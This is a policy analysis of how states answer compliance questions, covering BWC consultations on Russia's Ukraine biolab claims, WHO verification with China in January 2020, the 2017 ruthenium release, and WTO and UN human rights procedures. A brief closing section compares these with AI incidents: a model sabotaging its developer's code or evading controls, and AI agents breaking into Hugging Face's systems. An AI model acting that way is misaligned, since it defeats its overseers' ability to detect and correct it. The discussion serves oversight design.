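After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons sites and to give Soviet weapons scientists other work. The programme grew to include public health laboratories in several of the new states. In Ukraine it operated under a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and the Ukrainian Health Ministry. Within two weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia announced that it had found evidence of a Pentagon-financed military biological programme there. By the end of May it had taken the claim to the UN Security Council three times, with a dossier that eventually passed 300 pages.

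Russia sent its written questions to the United States only on 13 June, and asked for a reply within ten days. By the American account, which Zanders follows, Washington replied on time that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June, 16 days after sending its questions, it asked for a formal meeting. Cuba had spent six months on other channels before asking for one. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine.

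Eighty-nine members attended the meeting, which opened on 26 August, and they did most of their work between 5 and 9 September. It was again closed to outsiders, but this time governments could publish their papers. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) starts with the 2005 agreement, which it treats as the legal basis for the suspect projects. The United States and Ukraine answered over two days. The American delegation argued that much of the aid came under Article X of the treaty, which encourages members to share biological knowledge for peaceful purposes.

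Many of the papers that Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years, including the US embassy in Kyiv's site. If the substance of a reply is measured by the number of new facts in it, an innocent state's honest reply can score as badly as an evasive one when the state has already disclosed its projects and has little new to add.

The head of the Russian delegation said that "the overwhelming majority" of Russia's claims had gone unanswered. Zanders maintains that the United States and Ukraine dealt with the concerns they had been told about, and that Russia kept raising others. He has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at these meetings since 2009, so he isn't a neutral witness. But it is hard to dismiss his report that on the first day of the September session, before the other side had finished answering, the Russian delegation was already collecting signatures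 for a statement deploring the result.

Most governments that took a side rejected Russia's case. *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that backed the United States and Ukraine. No other state formally accused either country of a breach.

The meeting could not turn any of this into a finding without consensus. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) states, "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome." The members also welcomed the fact that the delegations "had sought to clarify their positions", a sentence they took almost word for word from the 1997 report. Russia was the accuser at Geneva, and the consensus rule let it keep treating every explanation as inadequate. When it was under suspicion in the Vienna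 Document cases, it had claimed the right to decide whether it owed an explanation.

### The Security Council vote

Article VI of the treaty lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council, and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. No member had used the article before. The negotiators had planned a companion resolution committing the Council to act on such complaints without vetoes, but they dropped it. A permanent member can therefore probably block an investigation of itself.

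Russia lodged its complaint and a draft resolution on 24 October 2022. The draft would have set up a commission of experts from the fifteen Council members and given it until 30 November to report. The Council's members included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three opposing votes. China argued that an investigation was legitimate because the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions.

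The elected members had agreed in advance to abstain together, though for different reasons. Several explained that a complainant who had failed to convince one body could not bring the same evidence to another. Some were open to an investigation in principle but wanted a proper mandate first. Russia reportedly did not take up their suggestions.

At the review conference that began later that month, Russia blocked any mention of either outcome, and the members could not agree on a final declaration. In August 2023 Russia submitted a new paper of questions about the same laboratories and told the other members that a state may invoke Article V as often as it likes. Because there was no finding, Russia has been able to describe its questions as still pending. This may be the procedure's main attraction for a government that cares more about the accusation than the reply.

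### Who sends the yearly declarations

Members agreed to make yearly declarations in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. There are now six forms, on which a state lists its high-security laboratories, biological defence programme and vaccine factories, and reports unusual outbreaks. It also describes its relevant laws and its policy on publishing research, and declares past weapons and defence programmes. Declarations are due each 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

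Few states took part at first. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's small support unit, said in a briefing that states had submitted more than 2,300 declarations since 1987 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). That is about 59 a year on average, with far more in recent years.

| Year | Returns | Approximate share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 99 | 54% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
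| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025, to mid-August | 102 | 54% |

The 2022 figure is from Zanders, and those for 2023 and 2024 are from CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the talks. The last is from Feakes, who expected 2025 to end above the 2024 record. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, after Feakes's unit had trained nearly 1,900 people. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that many governments that send no return lack staff or knowledge rather than the will to reply. Punctuality also improved, though only 67 states met the April deadline in 2025.

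By mid-August 2025 about 35 percent of that year's declarations were public, so an outside researcher could read current declarations from roughly one member in five. The other members can read them all, but few seem to do so regularly. At a workshop in 2024, Feakes's unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials who handle the declarations. Twenty-nine percent never looked at other countries' declarations, 30 percent hardly ever did, and 7 percent did so regularly. The sample was not representative, and officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the treaty are presumably more interested than most.

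Their returns may also be incomplete for innocent reasons. Feakes reported that in many countries the responsible official has no legal power to demand information from other ministries or from laboratories. Almost half of those surveyed felt they needed guidance or significant help to fill in the forms, and states interpret some of the questions differently. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list doubts about completeness and accuracy among the scheme's main problems, along with low participation, restricted access and a shortage of analysis. The accuracy of most returns is unknown, because calculating an error rate would require comparing the forms with what is inside the laboratories, and the treaty gives nobody the right to enter them.

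### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union, a depositary of the treaty, sent declarations from the first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was hidden behind Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The declarations did not expose the programme. Western governments learned its extent largely from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Ken Alibek in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia admitted to past offensive work in its declaration for that year.

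A state could submit its forms and still conceal a weapons programme. It could leave buildings out, or it could declare a building but misstate its purpose, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The forms of the late 1980s had no question about offensive programmes. Members added one only in 1991, and a state willing to break the treaty would hardly have hesitated to make a false entry.

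A declaration then reveals little. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 states have secret programmes, and that 3 of those 5 file declarations to look respectable. If 57 of the 95 innocent states also file, 3 of the 60 declarations, or 5 percent, come from states with secret programmes. The share among all 100 states is also 5 percent, so knowing only that a state has filed does not help a reader judge whether it has a secret programme. The same is true of the 40 states that do not file. Filing starts to distinguish the two groups only if lying is risky, which requires that someone be able to check the declarations.

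### Trust or false assurance

A good argument for the declarations is that members can compare them with other evidence. If a state has declared four high-security laboratories and satellite images or a defector's account suggests there is a fifth, other members can ask specifically about that laboratory, and the state has to explain why its own signed return left it out. Filling in the forms also obliges a government to find out what its laboratories are doing, which not every government knows. Defenders of the declarations don't claim that they detect cheating, and Feakes told members that the forms were never designed for assessing compliance and cannot replace verification.

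The opposing argument is that a complete set of forms makes a state look compliant even though nobody has checked. The Ukrainian case gives some support to both sides. During the Security Council debates, the UN disarmament office repeatedly said that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and Zanders thinks this strongly influenced the elected members. Russia objected that the office was relying on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. The objection was self-serving, but it was correct about the method, and the office itself said it had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate. The reassurance was very probably justified in this case, but a state with a hidden programme and complete declarations could have obtained much the same statement.

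Some governments have invited foreign experts to check part of their declarations by visiting facilities. In 2018 Georgia let foreign experts into a laboratory near Tbilisi where Russia had long alleged weapons work. Russia declined its invitation, saying that such visits have no formal status under the treaty. The host chooses the site and the date, so these visits will mostly help states that have nothing to hide.

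On balance, the declarations seem worth having as a record to check against other sources. They give false assurance when people treat a filed form as proof of good conduct. So few people read them that neither the benefit nor the false assurance can be very large at present. In the 2024 survey, 77 percent of the officials saw value in discussing the declarations collectively, which would give them at least some readers. AI companies' reports on themselves to the OECD can also be treated either as a record to check or as proof of good conduct.

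### Where the talks stand

Members tried in the 1990s to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the attempt ended in 2001. They did not take up verification again until the review conference of December 2022, which created a working group. The group's mandate covers compliance and verification as well as transparency, and allows for "possible legally binding measures" (text kept by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, 2026).

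When the group met for the ninth time in August 2026, it was negotiating a draft that would set up a further open-ended group to discuss verification, rather than designing inspections. Delegations were still arguing over what the new group may discuss and whether any arrangement it considers could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions about the second point. Russia wanted the members to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the draft.

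The session ended better than it began. On 21 August the members agreed on the whole section about the yearly declarations and almost all of the list of topics for the verification talks. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the support unit's calculation, delegations had formally or informally accepted 93.5 percent of the draft text. The remaining disputes included the role of consensus, the rule that prevented a finding in both 1997 and 2022.

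The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The members accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the entire report, so if they do not, none of them has to stand by the parts it approved.

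## Disease outbreaks and radioactive releases: asking a state about an accident

The formal meetings in Geneva dealt with events that were months or years old. Governments have less time in an outbreak, because an infected passenger can be on another continent within a day. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty among 196 states, a government has 24 hours to respond when the World Health Organization (WHO) asks about a suspected outbreak on its territory. The duty is legally binding, but the regulations provide no penalty for answering late or not at all.

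Governments had been revising the International Health Regulations for about a decade when the respiratory disease SARS spread from China in 2003. China had reported the outbreak late, and the shock led governments to finish the revision. The new text, in force since 2007, lets WHO consider reports from sources other than the government concerned.

### How a verification request works

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. Governments are supposed to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. WHO uses verification requests when it instead hears about an event from another source, such as a newspaper, a doctor or a neighbouring country.

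Article 9 requires WHO to assess such a report and consult the government before acting on it. Under Article 10, WHO then asks the government to verify the report and specifies which reports it is asking about. Within 24 hours, the government must send WHO an initial reply or acknowledgement and any available public health information. It must also send the fuller details that go with a notification, including, where possible, laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions affecting the spread of the disease. Article 10 sets no deadline for these details, which other countries need most.

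The word "available" leaves more room for delay. A ministry that hasn't yet collected the figures from its hospitals can truthfully say it has none. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a 2006 analysis of the rules, predicted that speed would depend more on local and regional health services than on the final message from the capital to WHO.

WHO must also offer to help assess the outbreak, possibly with experts on site. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states. Because this depends on a refusal, a government can probably avoid it by accepting help in principle and then arguing about dates and visas.

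Article 11 obliges WHO to send all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But WHO generally has to withhold from other states what a government reported in a notification or consultation until, for example, it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease has crossed a border. It may release this information to the public only if other information about the outbreak is already public. These restrictions encourage governments to report early, since they can do so without immediately losing tourists and trade. They also mean that other governments may learn of an outbreak later than WHO does.

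### Wuhan, 31 December 2019 to mid-January 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. The best outside account of the next few weeks is *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request. On 31 December WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission, and headquarters saw news reports. WHO's regional office then asked China for further information.

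WHO's timeline dates the formal request to 1 January 2020. On 2 January, WHO's representative in China repeated the request and offered help. Chinese officials gave their first substantial reply on 3 January, when they also met WHO staff for a technical briefing. That was about two days after the request, so China missed the 24-hour deadline for available information, although it may have acknowledged the request sooner.

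| Date in January 2020 | What China reported or released | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 44 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, 11 of them severe | The genome of the virus, which a Wuhan laboratory had almost completely sequenced the day before |
| 9 January | The cause was a new coronavirus | The genome |
| 11 and 12 January | The genome, 41 confirmed cases and one death | Detailed patient data and any clear evidence of spread between people |

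WHO quickly passed on the first reply, posting a message on Twitter on 4 January and alerting all governments through its secure website on 5 January. The alert repeated the Chinese investigators' preliminary view that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people. A week later WHO reported, again based on Chinese information, that there had been no new cases since 3 January.

Laboratories needed the virus's genome to build a reliable test. According to an Associated Press investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), China withheld it for more than a week after three government laboratories had decoded it. All three had finished by 3 January, according to Health Policy Watch's summary of the investigation, *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*.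 Government laboratories released their sequences only after another Chinese laboratory had posted one on a virologists' website on 11 January. WHO published its first test protocol two days later, and might have done so about a week sooner if the genome had been released earlier.

The statement about transmission turned out to be wrong. Later studies linked only 55 to 66 percent of the early confirmed cases to the seafood market where officials first looked for the source, and the panel considers it very likely that people were already infecting one another in December. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January, and Japan reported one on 15 January. Chinese television confirmed transmission between people on 20 January. The authorities locked down Wuhan three days later, after people had been leaving the city for weeks with few restrictions.

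It is unclear how much of this officials in Beijing knew when they replied. The panel warns against hindsight and stresses how uncertain everyone was. The Associated Press blamed tight controls on information and rivalry within the Chinese health system. This explanation doesn't require that senior leaders decided to deceive WHO, but it doesn't excuse withholding a finished genome either. A request for information "available" to a government works badly when officials are afraid to report information to their superiors.

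### What the reviews concluded

The panel's interim report of January 2021, as described in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully and that WHO was slow to sound the alarm. The later account credits the Wuhan clinicians who investigated the first clusters, and credits WHO for requesting information at once. But it concludes that information about the cases came too slowly, that some duties to share information are too vague, and that the alert system is too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

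WHO had repeatedly thanked China in public for sharing the genome "immediately", but the Los Angeles Times reported that its officials were privately frustrated that they could not get the data they needed. WHO could not compel China to hand over anything and still needed access to Wuhan, so its leaders presumably judged that praise would get more than criticism. Perhaps it did, since a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts went ahead in February. But the praise also gave other governments the impression that China was answering well, and spared China the embarrassment that might have discouraged a slow answer.

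The panel's main report recommended that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without the affected government's approval, and have access to outbreak sites at short notice. Both powers would have made WHO less dependent on the government it was questioning.

### How often states answer, and how fast

Governments other than China have also answered late. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) says that WHO staff routinely ask states to verify reports from informal sources, and that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023. It gives no response rate or average delay. A dashboard from PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, counts the signals PAHO asked governments to verify, the signals governments discarded and the events they confirmed. These counts are useful, but measuring response speed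 would also require the times of each request and reply.

*Rumors of disease in the global village* examines the verification system that WHO ran between July 1997 and July 1999, when states had no general legal duty to answer its questions about possible outbreaks. WHO verified most reports within a few days, and important ones usually in less than 48 hours. It circulated 246 outbreak reports in a weekly list. The study followed up 69 other events that had initially looked important but did not appear in the list. WHO never finished verifying seven of these, or 10 percent.

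These figures measure how long WHO took to settle the matter, which may have involved its own staff or local contacts as well as the government. They still suggest that governments answered for reasons other than a legal deadline. Most questions were probably easy ones about familiar diseases, and a country that needed vaccines or laboratory help had good reason to reply. The study can't show how these governments would have behaved if an honest answer had threatened their trade.

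As with the Vienna Document, states respond much better to routine forms than to questions about a particular event. For 2023, 194 of the 196 states submitted the annual assessment of their own health systems. In the same year, only half of the national contact offices, which are supposed to be reachable at all hours, updated their contact details.

A completed self-assessment is a poor predictor of how well a country will cope with an outbreak. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found no relation between countries' rankings on these self-assessments and other measures of preparedness and how well they contained COVID-19.

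### What changed in September 2025

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024. The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025 and were due to take effect a year later for four states that had rejected an earlier set of changes. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that follows the negotiations, counts 11 rejections and two reservations. The United States rejected the amendments.

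The 24-hour deadline is unchanged. The main change to verification is that, under Article 10, WHO "should" rather than "may" share its information with other states if a government refuses help and the risk is large enough. WHO must still take the government's views into account. Similarly, under Article 8, governments "should" rather than "may" consult WHO about events that they don't have to notify.

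The United States proposed a stronger rule in 2022, before it turned against the amendments. Its draft gave a government 48 hours to accept WHO's offer, after which WHO would have had to share the information. The final text has no such time limit.

The new verb may help a WHO official who wants to warn other countries but expects an angry response, because the official can now cite a rule. It adds no pressure on a government that has accepted the offer but is slow to follow through, which is roughly what happened in January 2020. The amendments also create a committee of member states to help put the regulations into practice, but under its terms the committee is non-punitive. The governments that wrote the new text evidently preferred to keep control over what WHO learns from them.

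### The ruthenium cloud, autumn 2017

In late September and early October 2017, air-monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms inside nuclear reactors. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone there, but no country had reported an accident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, asked its members in the region for their measurements and for information about any event that might explain them. Most European countries reported readings, but none admitted a release. The response rate alone would therefore make the request look successful, even though the government that knew the cause, if any did, had not disclosed it.

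The legal duty to report an accident was also weak. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It obliges a state to report an accident if radioactive material crosses, or may cross, a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government could argue that harmless traces abroad did not meet this test. The state with the information is the first to judge whether it has to share it, as when Russia claimed that its troop movements were not "unusual".

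Scientists then worked backwards from the measurements to the source. The filters had caught almost nothing but ruthenium. A damaged reactor would also have released other substances, such as radioactive iodine and caesium, so investigators turned to plants that process used nuclear fuel. To locate the release, they combined wind records with the times at which each station detected the cloud. In November France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, concluded that the release had most probably occurred between the Volga and the Ural mountains in the last week of September. It estimated the amount at 100 to 300 terabecquerels. If the accident had happened in France, the authorities would have had to protect people within a few kilometres of the site.

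Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, narrowed the source of the release to the southern Urals. They also estimated the age of the material. Used fuel contains both ruthenium-103, half of which decays every 39 days, and ruthenium-106, which takes about a year to halve. The less ruthenium-103 remains relative to ruthenium-106, the longer ago the fuel left the reactor. They found that it had left about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for fuel in a processing plant.

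Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex, processes used fuel in that region. It also had an order for a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which required recently used fuel. Masson and colleagues suggest that the release may be connected with that work. They have strong evidence that the release came from the region, but only circumstantial evidence that it came from Mayak.

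Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its facilities. In October it said that monitoring had found no ruthenium-106 in Russia, apart from one reading in St Petersburg. The next month Russia's own weather service published measurements from late September showing greatly raised levels near Mayak. At one station, Argayash, the level was almost a thousand times that of the month before. Rosatom still denied responsibility. A commission it set up cleared Mayak and suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no record of a satellite carrying ruthenium falling to Earth at the time.

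### What independent evidence can do

The Chernobyl accident better shows the value of having evidence when asking a state about an accident. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. The wind direction suggested that it came from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it and at first received a denial, but Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

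The two nuclear cases suggest that evidence makes denial riskier but not always a bad choice. Suppose a government loses 20 points, through embarrassment and lost trade, if it admits an accident. If it denies the accident, it loses nothing if the denial holds and 50 points if the denial is exposed. Admitting the accident is then better when the chance of exposure is above 40 percent, and another country's measurements can raise the chance above that level. But if the government would lose only 25 points from an exposed denial, because nobody does much about it, admission is better only when the chance is above 80 percent.

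In 1986 the Soviet government had a burning reactor and an evacuated city to hide, and the fallout endangered neighbouring countries. If Mayak was the source of the 2017 cloud, the release left the plant intact and did no harm abroad. The evidence identified a region but not a building, so Rosatom could offer another explanation, and it seems to have faced few consequences for doing so.

China's answers in January 2020 also roughly followed what outsiders already knew. WHO knew about the cluster from the Wuhan bulletin, and China confirmed it within days. Government laboratories released the genome after another laboratory had already published it. Officials confirmed transmission between people after Thailand and Japan had found infected travellers. This order doesn't prove that outside evidence forced each answer, because Chinese scientists were learning more in the same weeks. But China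 would have found it hard to keep reporting 41 cases in one city while other countries were finding more.

Evidence also lets a government ask a more specific question. A state can answer "Have you had an accident?" with a one-word denial. A government that knows roughly where and when the release happened can ask about a particular plant's operations on particular days and compare the reply with its own readings. The evidence is still valuable if no useful answer comes. European governments never received an explanation from Russia, but they learned quite soon that the cloud was harmless to their populations and roughly where it came from.

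Evidence is easiest to collect about accidents that are already hard to hide. A request is most needed when the state being asked holds nearly all the facts, but that is also when the state can most safely ignore it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of the difficulties in Wuhan would recur at an AI company. The engineers on duty will usually see an incident first, as the doctors did, and the legal department or the government may hear a milder version days later. The first account may be wrong even if it is honest. A good request would therefore ask for the raw records as well as an explanation, and set a date for an update. Fear of lawsuits can also delay a developer's answer, much as fear of travel bans delays a government's.

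Disease outbreaks and radioactive releases can leave evidence in other countries, but an AI incident may not. Foreign doctors can test infected travellers, and anyone downwind of a radioactive release can sample the air with a filter. An AI model that sabotages its developer's code or evades the controls on an internal test may do so entirely on the company's own computers. No foreign laboratory will detect it, and a government may not know that there is anything to ask about.

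Incidents with outside victims are different because the victims have their own records, as the AI-model platform Hugging Face did when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. But those records may not show whose model was responsible. With ruthenium, scientists could estimate its age from the material itself and use weather data to trace where it had been. An attacker can route its traffic through several countries, so a government could easily send its question to the wrong one.

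AI has some possible substitutes for the air filters that detect radioactive releases. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale to the public, but not the version a company uses internally. Cloud providers have records of what ran on their machines. Employees can report what they saw, as doctors do in an outbreak, but they need more protection than the International Health Regulations offer. Article 9 lets WHO keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified", which gives little assurance to an engineer who could lose a job for reporting.

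Governments could also borrow WHO's method of circulating information in confidence before publishing it, since the details of an AI incident may help someone repeat it. WHO's secure website had 1,067 users designated by governments at the end of 2023. Although that audience is reasonable for measles case counts, it is far too large for details of how a model escaped its controls.

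## Trade and human rights bodies: questions asked as routine

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) question one another at scheduled meetings several times a year, so no particular event has to prompt the questions. Most large trading countries both ask and answer at the same meeting. UN human rights committees question every state that has joined the relevant treaty, whatever its record. Questions asked on a schedule imply little accusation, as with the yearly exchange of military data.

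### Questions in the trade committees

A government that plans a new rule on wine labels or toy safety generally has to notify the WTO if the rule could significantly affect trade. Foreign exporters study the draft and complain to their own governments, which may then raise a "specific trade concern". The Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade hears concerns about product standards and testing, and another committee hears those about food safety and animal and plant health. Delegates ask what the rule is for, why a less restrictive one would not work and when it will take effect. The government responsible answers in front of the other members. If the answer is poor, the complaining government can raise the same concern again at later meetings.

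WTO members have a legal duty to explain the justification for a technical rule when another member asks. A government that remains dissatisfied can bring a formal dispute, but few do. From 1995 until early 2019, members sent about 34,000 notifications of technical rules and raised 580 concerns. Only six disputes reached a report by the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal.

Studies of the committees agree on this pattern. *In the Shadow of the DSU* (Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström, 2013) reports that the overwhelming majority of concerns in both committees never become formal disputes, and *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes* (Holzer, 2018) finds that most disappear from the agenda. In *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns*, Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020) examined the content of 555 concerns about technical rules from 1995 to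 2018. They conclude that members use the concerns to get newer and better information than the notifications contain, to monitor one another and to settle disagreements without litigation. All three worked at the WTO and were therefore assessing their own institution, but their finding about information addresses the substance of the exchanges, which most statistics on requests leave out.

A concern can leave the agenda without having received a good answer. The other government may have explained or changed its rule, but the exporter may also have redesigned the product or given up on the market. The number of disputes would be the same in each case. Downs and colleagues would add that governments probably settle the easy disagreements in committee and never resolve the hard ones.

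The committees also do not show what questions achieve without enforcement, because a delegate who gives an evasive answer knows that a lawsuit could follow under the WTO's litigation rules, the Dispute Settlement Understanding (the "DSU" in the title by Horn and colleagues). That threat has been weaker since December 2019, when the Appellate Body no longer had enough judges to hear appeals. A government that loses a case can now often stall by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Comparing answers from before and after that date would fairly test how much the threat mattered, but all three studies rely on earlier data.

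### Two requests to China

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has a separate procedure for asking about laws and court decisions. Under Article 63.3, each member "shall be prepared to supply" such information when another member requests it in writing. This duty is legally binding, but a government could argue that the wording only requires it to be willing to send the information, or that the request falls outside what the article covers.

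On 25 October 2005 the United States, Japan and Switzerland each sent China a letter under this article. The American letter, published in the WTO's *Request for Information Pursuant to Article 63.3 of the TRIPS Agreement* (2005), opens by welcoming China's efforts to keep other members informed, and the Swiss and Japanese letters are just as polite. The United States asked for details of enforcement cases that China had identified for 2001 to 2004, along with relevant cases from 2005. All three governments requested a written response by the end of January.

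The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said it wanted to pinpoint where enforcement was breaking down "so we can decide appropriate next steps". Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China Pressed Over Piracy* (2005) thought those steps could include a WTO case against China. China was therefore deciding whether to provide information that the US could use against it in such a case.

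At the meeting where the letters came up, a Chinese delegate argued that Article 63 did not oblige China to meet the American request, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US, Switzerland, Japan Launch New WTO Probe on China's IP Enforcement* (2005). China still replied to the United States on 22 December, 58 days after the request and well before the deadline. The reply evidently left out much of what the United States wanted. Intellectual Property Watch's *USTR Clarifies Demand for Details on China's IPR Enforcement Cases* (2006) reports that the American ambassador wrote again on 20 January to clarify the legal basis for insisting on the details.

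In 2007 the United States brought a dispute about Chinese enforcement. In 2009 the panel upheld some of its claims but rejected one about the thresholds for criminal prosecution, because the United States had not produced enough evidence about the Chinese market. It is impossible to say whether the case details would have changed that result, but China's caution in 2005 looks sensible in hindsight.

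The European Union made the second request in 2021. Chinese courts had begun to issue anti-suit injunctions, which forbid a company to pursue a related case in another country. The disputes were over patents that phone makers need in order to follow common technical standards. The EU asked for information about three decisions. China did not supply it and took much the same position as in 2005, that TRIPS did not require it to respond.

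This time the EU followed its request with a dispute, DS611, which it began on 18 February 2022. Its claims, listed in USTR's *Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, included challenges to the injunctions and to China's failure to supply the information. The panel's findings became public in April 2025. According to JD Supra's *EU v China*, the panel found that China had a policy of issuing the injunctions, but it rejected the EU's claims except those about the transparency of court rulings. Third World Network reports that the panel also found that China "was not prepared to supply the information", which breached the first sentence of Article 63.3.

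Both sides appealed. Since the Appellate Body could not sit, the case went to arbitrators under an arrangement that some members had set up as a substitute. China challenged the panel's reading of the separate duty to publish court decisions "of general application", arguing that it covered only decisions with a narrowly defined and binding rule-making effect. In *China* (2025), DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, called China's reading incorrect and warned that it could reduce access to important information. The first sentence of Article 63.3 covers the same sort of information as the publishing duty, so a narrower duty would also limit what other governments can demand through requests.

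The award of 21 July 2025 attracted attention mainly because the arbitrators read TRIPS as limiting what one member's courts may do to frustrate patent rights in another. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises this reading as a threat to the autonomy of national courts. The panel's finding that China should have been prepared to supply the information appears to stand.

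Litigation provided an outside body that could decide whether the duty applied, which the OSCE and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. In 2005 China and the United States could each keep to their own reading of Article 63.3 indefinitely, but since 2025 there has been a ruling against outright refusal. However, that ruling came about four years after the request, too late to help much in getting information, and by then the EU had argued its whole case without China's answer. The panel was also dealing with a refusal, and a long reply with few facts would be harder to condemn.

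The threat of a dispute can discourage silence, but it can also make answers less frank. The same problem can arise wherever the body asking the questions can also punish, including when the European Union questions AI providers.

### Reports to the human rights committees

Nine core UN human rights treaties cover subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of children. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) describes the treaties' reporting system. A state that joins one generally has to report every two to five years on how it has carried out the treaty. The duty is legally binding, but a state that never reports faces no sanction. Member states nominate and elect up to 23 independent experts to each committee that reads the reports. By 2017, the committees had received an average of 129 reports a year.

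After a report arrives, the committee invites a government delegation to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. One or more members, acting as rapporteurs for the country, look for missing information and for earlier recommendations on which the government has made no progress. The other members then add their own questions. The delegation answers on the spot or promises a written reply. Afterwards the committee publishes its conclusions and recommends reforms. Most lawyers do not regard these recommendations as binding.

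States were submitting reports before the committees began issuing these conclusions. In 1980 most members of the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, wanted to comment on individual states, but a minority backed East Germany's view that this would interfere in states' internal affairs. Throughout the 1980s, a Soviet-coordinated bloc kept the committees from passing judgment on particular countries, although they could still question governments about their reports.

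Some committees now also send a list of questions before a government writes its report, and accept the answers as the report. This saves the government from writing a long general document and stops it from choosing which subjects to discuss. The UN General Assembly encouraged all the committees to offer this option in 2014.

Many governments fail to report at all, and the data in the reports they do submit are often inconsistent or meaningless. Richer states are much more likely to report. States with a national human rights institution, a public body that can supply facts and knows the procedure, are also much more likely to report under the treaties on torture and children's rights. States also report more when their neighbours do. Creamer and Simmons add that undemocratic states and states with poor human rights records do not systematically avoid reporting. Chayes and Chayes's explanation,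 that states lack capacity more often than will, therefore fits routine reporting fairly well.

The committees are short of capacity. Members are unpaid, and they sometimes take more than a year to respond to a report. According to the United Nations, 316 state reports were waiting for review on 30 June 2025, about two and a half years' worth at the earlier average of 129 a year. The United Nations had cancelled the committees' third session of the year for lack of money. Governments have little reason to treat a deadline as urgent when the committee may not read their report until long afterwards.

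### Letters from UN experts

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints independent experts to monitor particular subjects or countries. An expert who hears about a jailed journalist or a polluting mine, for example, can write to the government or company concerned, describe the allegation and ask for an explanation. The recipient has no treaty duty to reply. The UN publishes most letters and replies after 60 days, and letters about laws and policies after 48 hours.

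The UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) records that the experts sent 665 letters to 124 states and 145 other recipients in 2024 and received 349 replies to them. Some letters drew more than one reply, so at most 52 percent were answered. The UN classed 308 of the replies as substantive, equal to about 46 percent of the number of letters sent.

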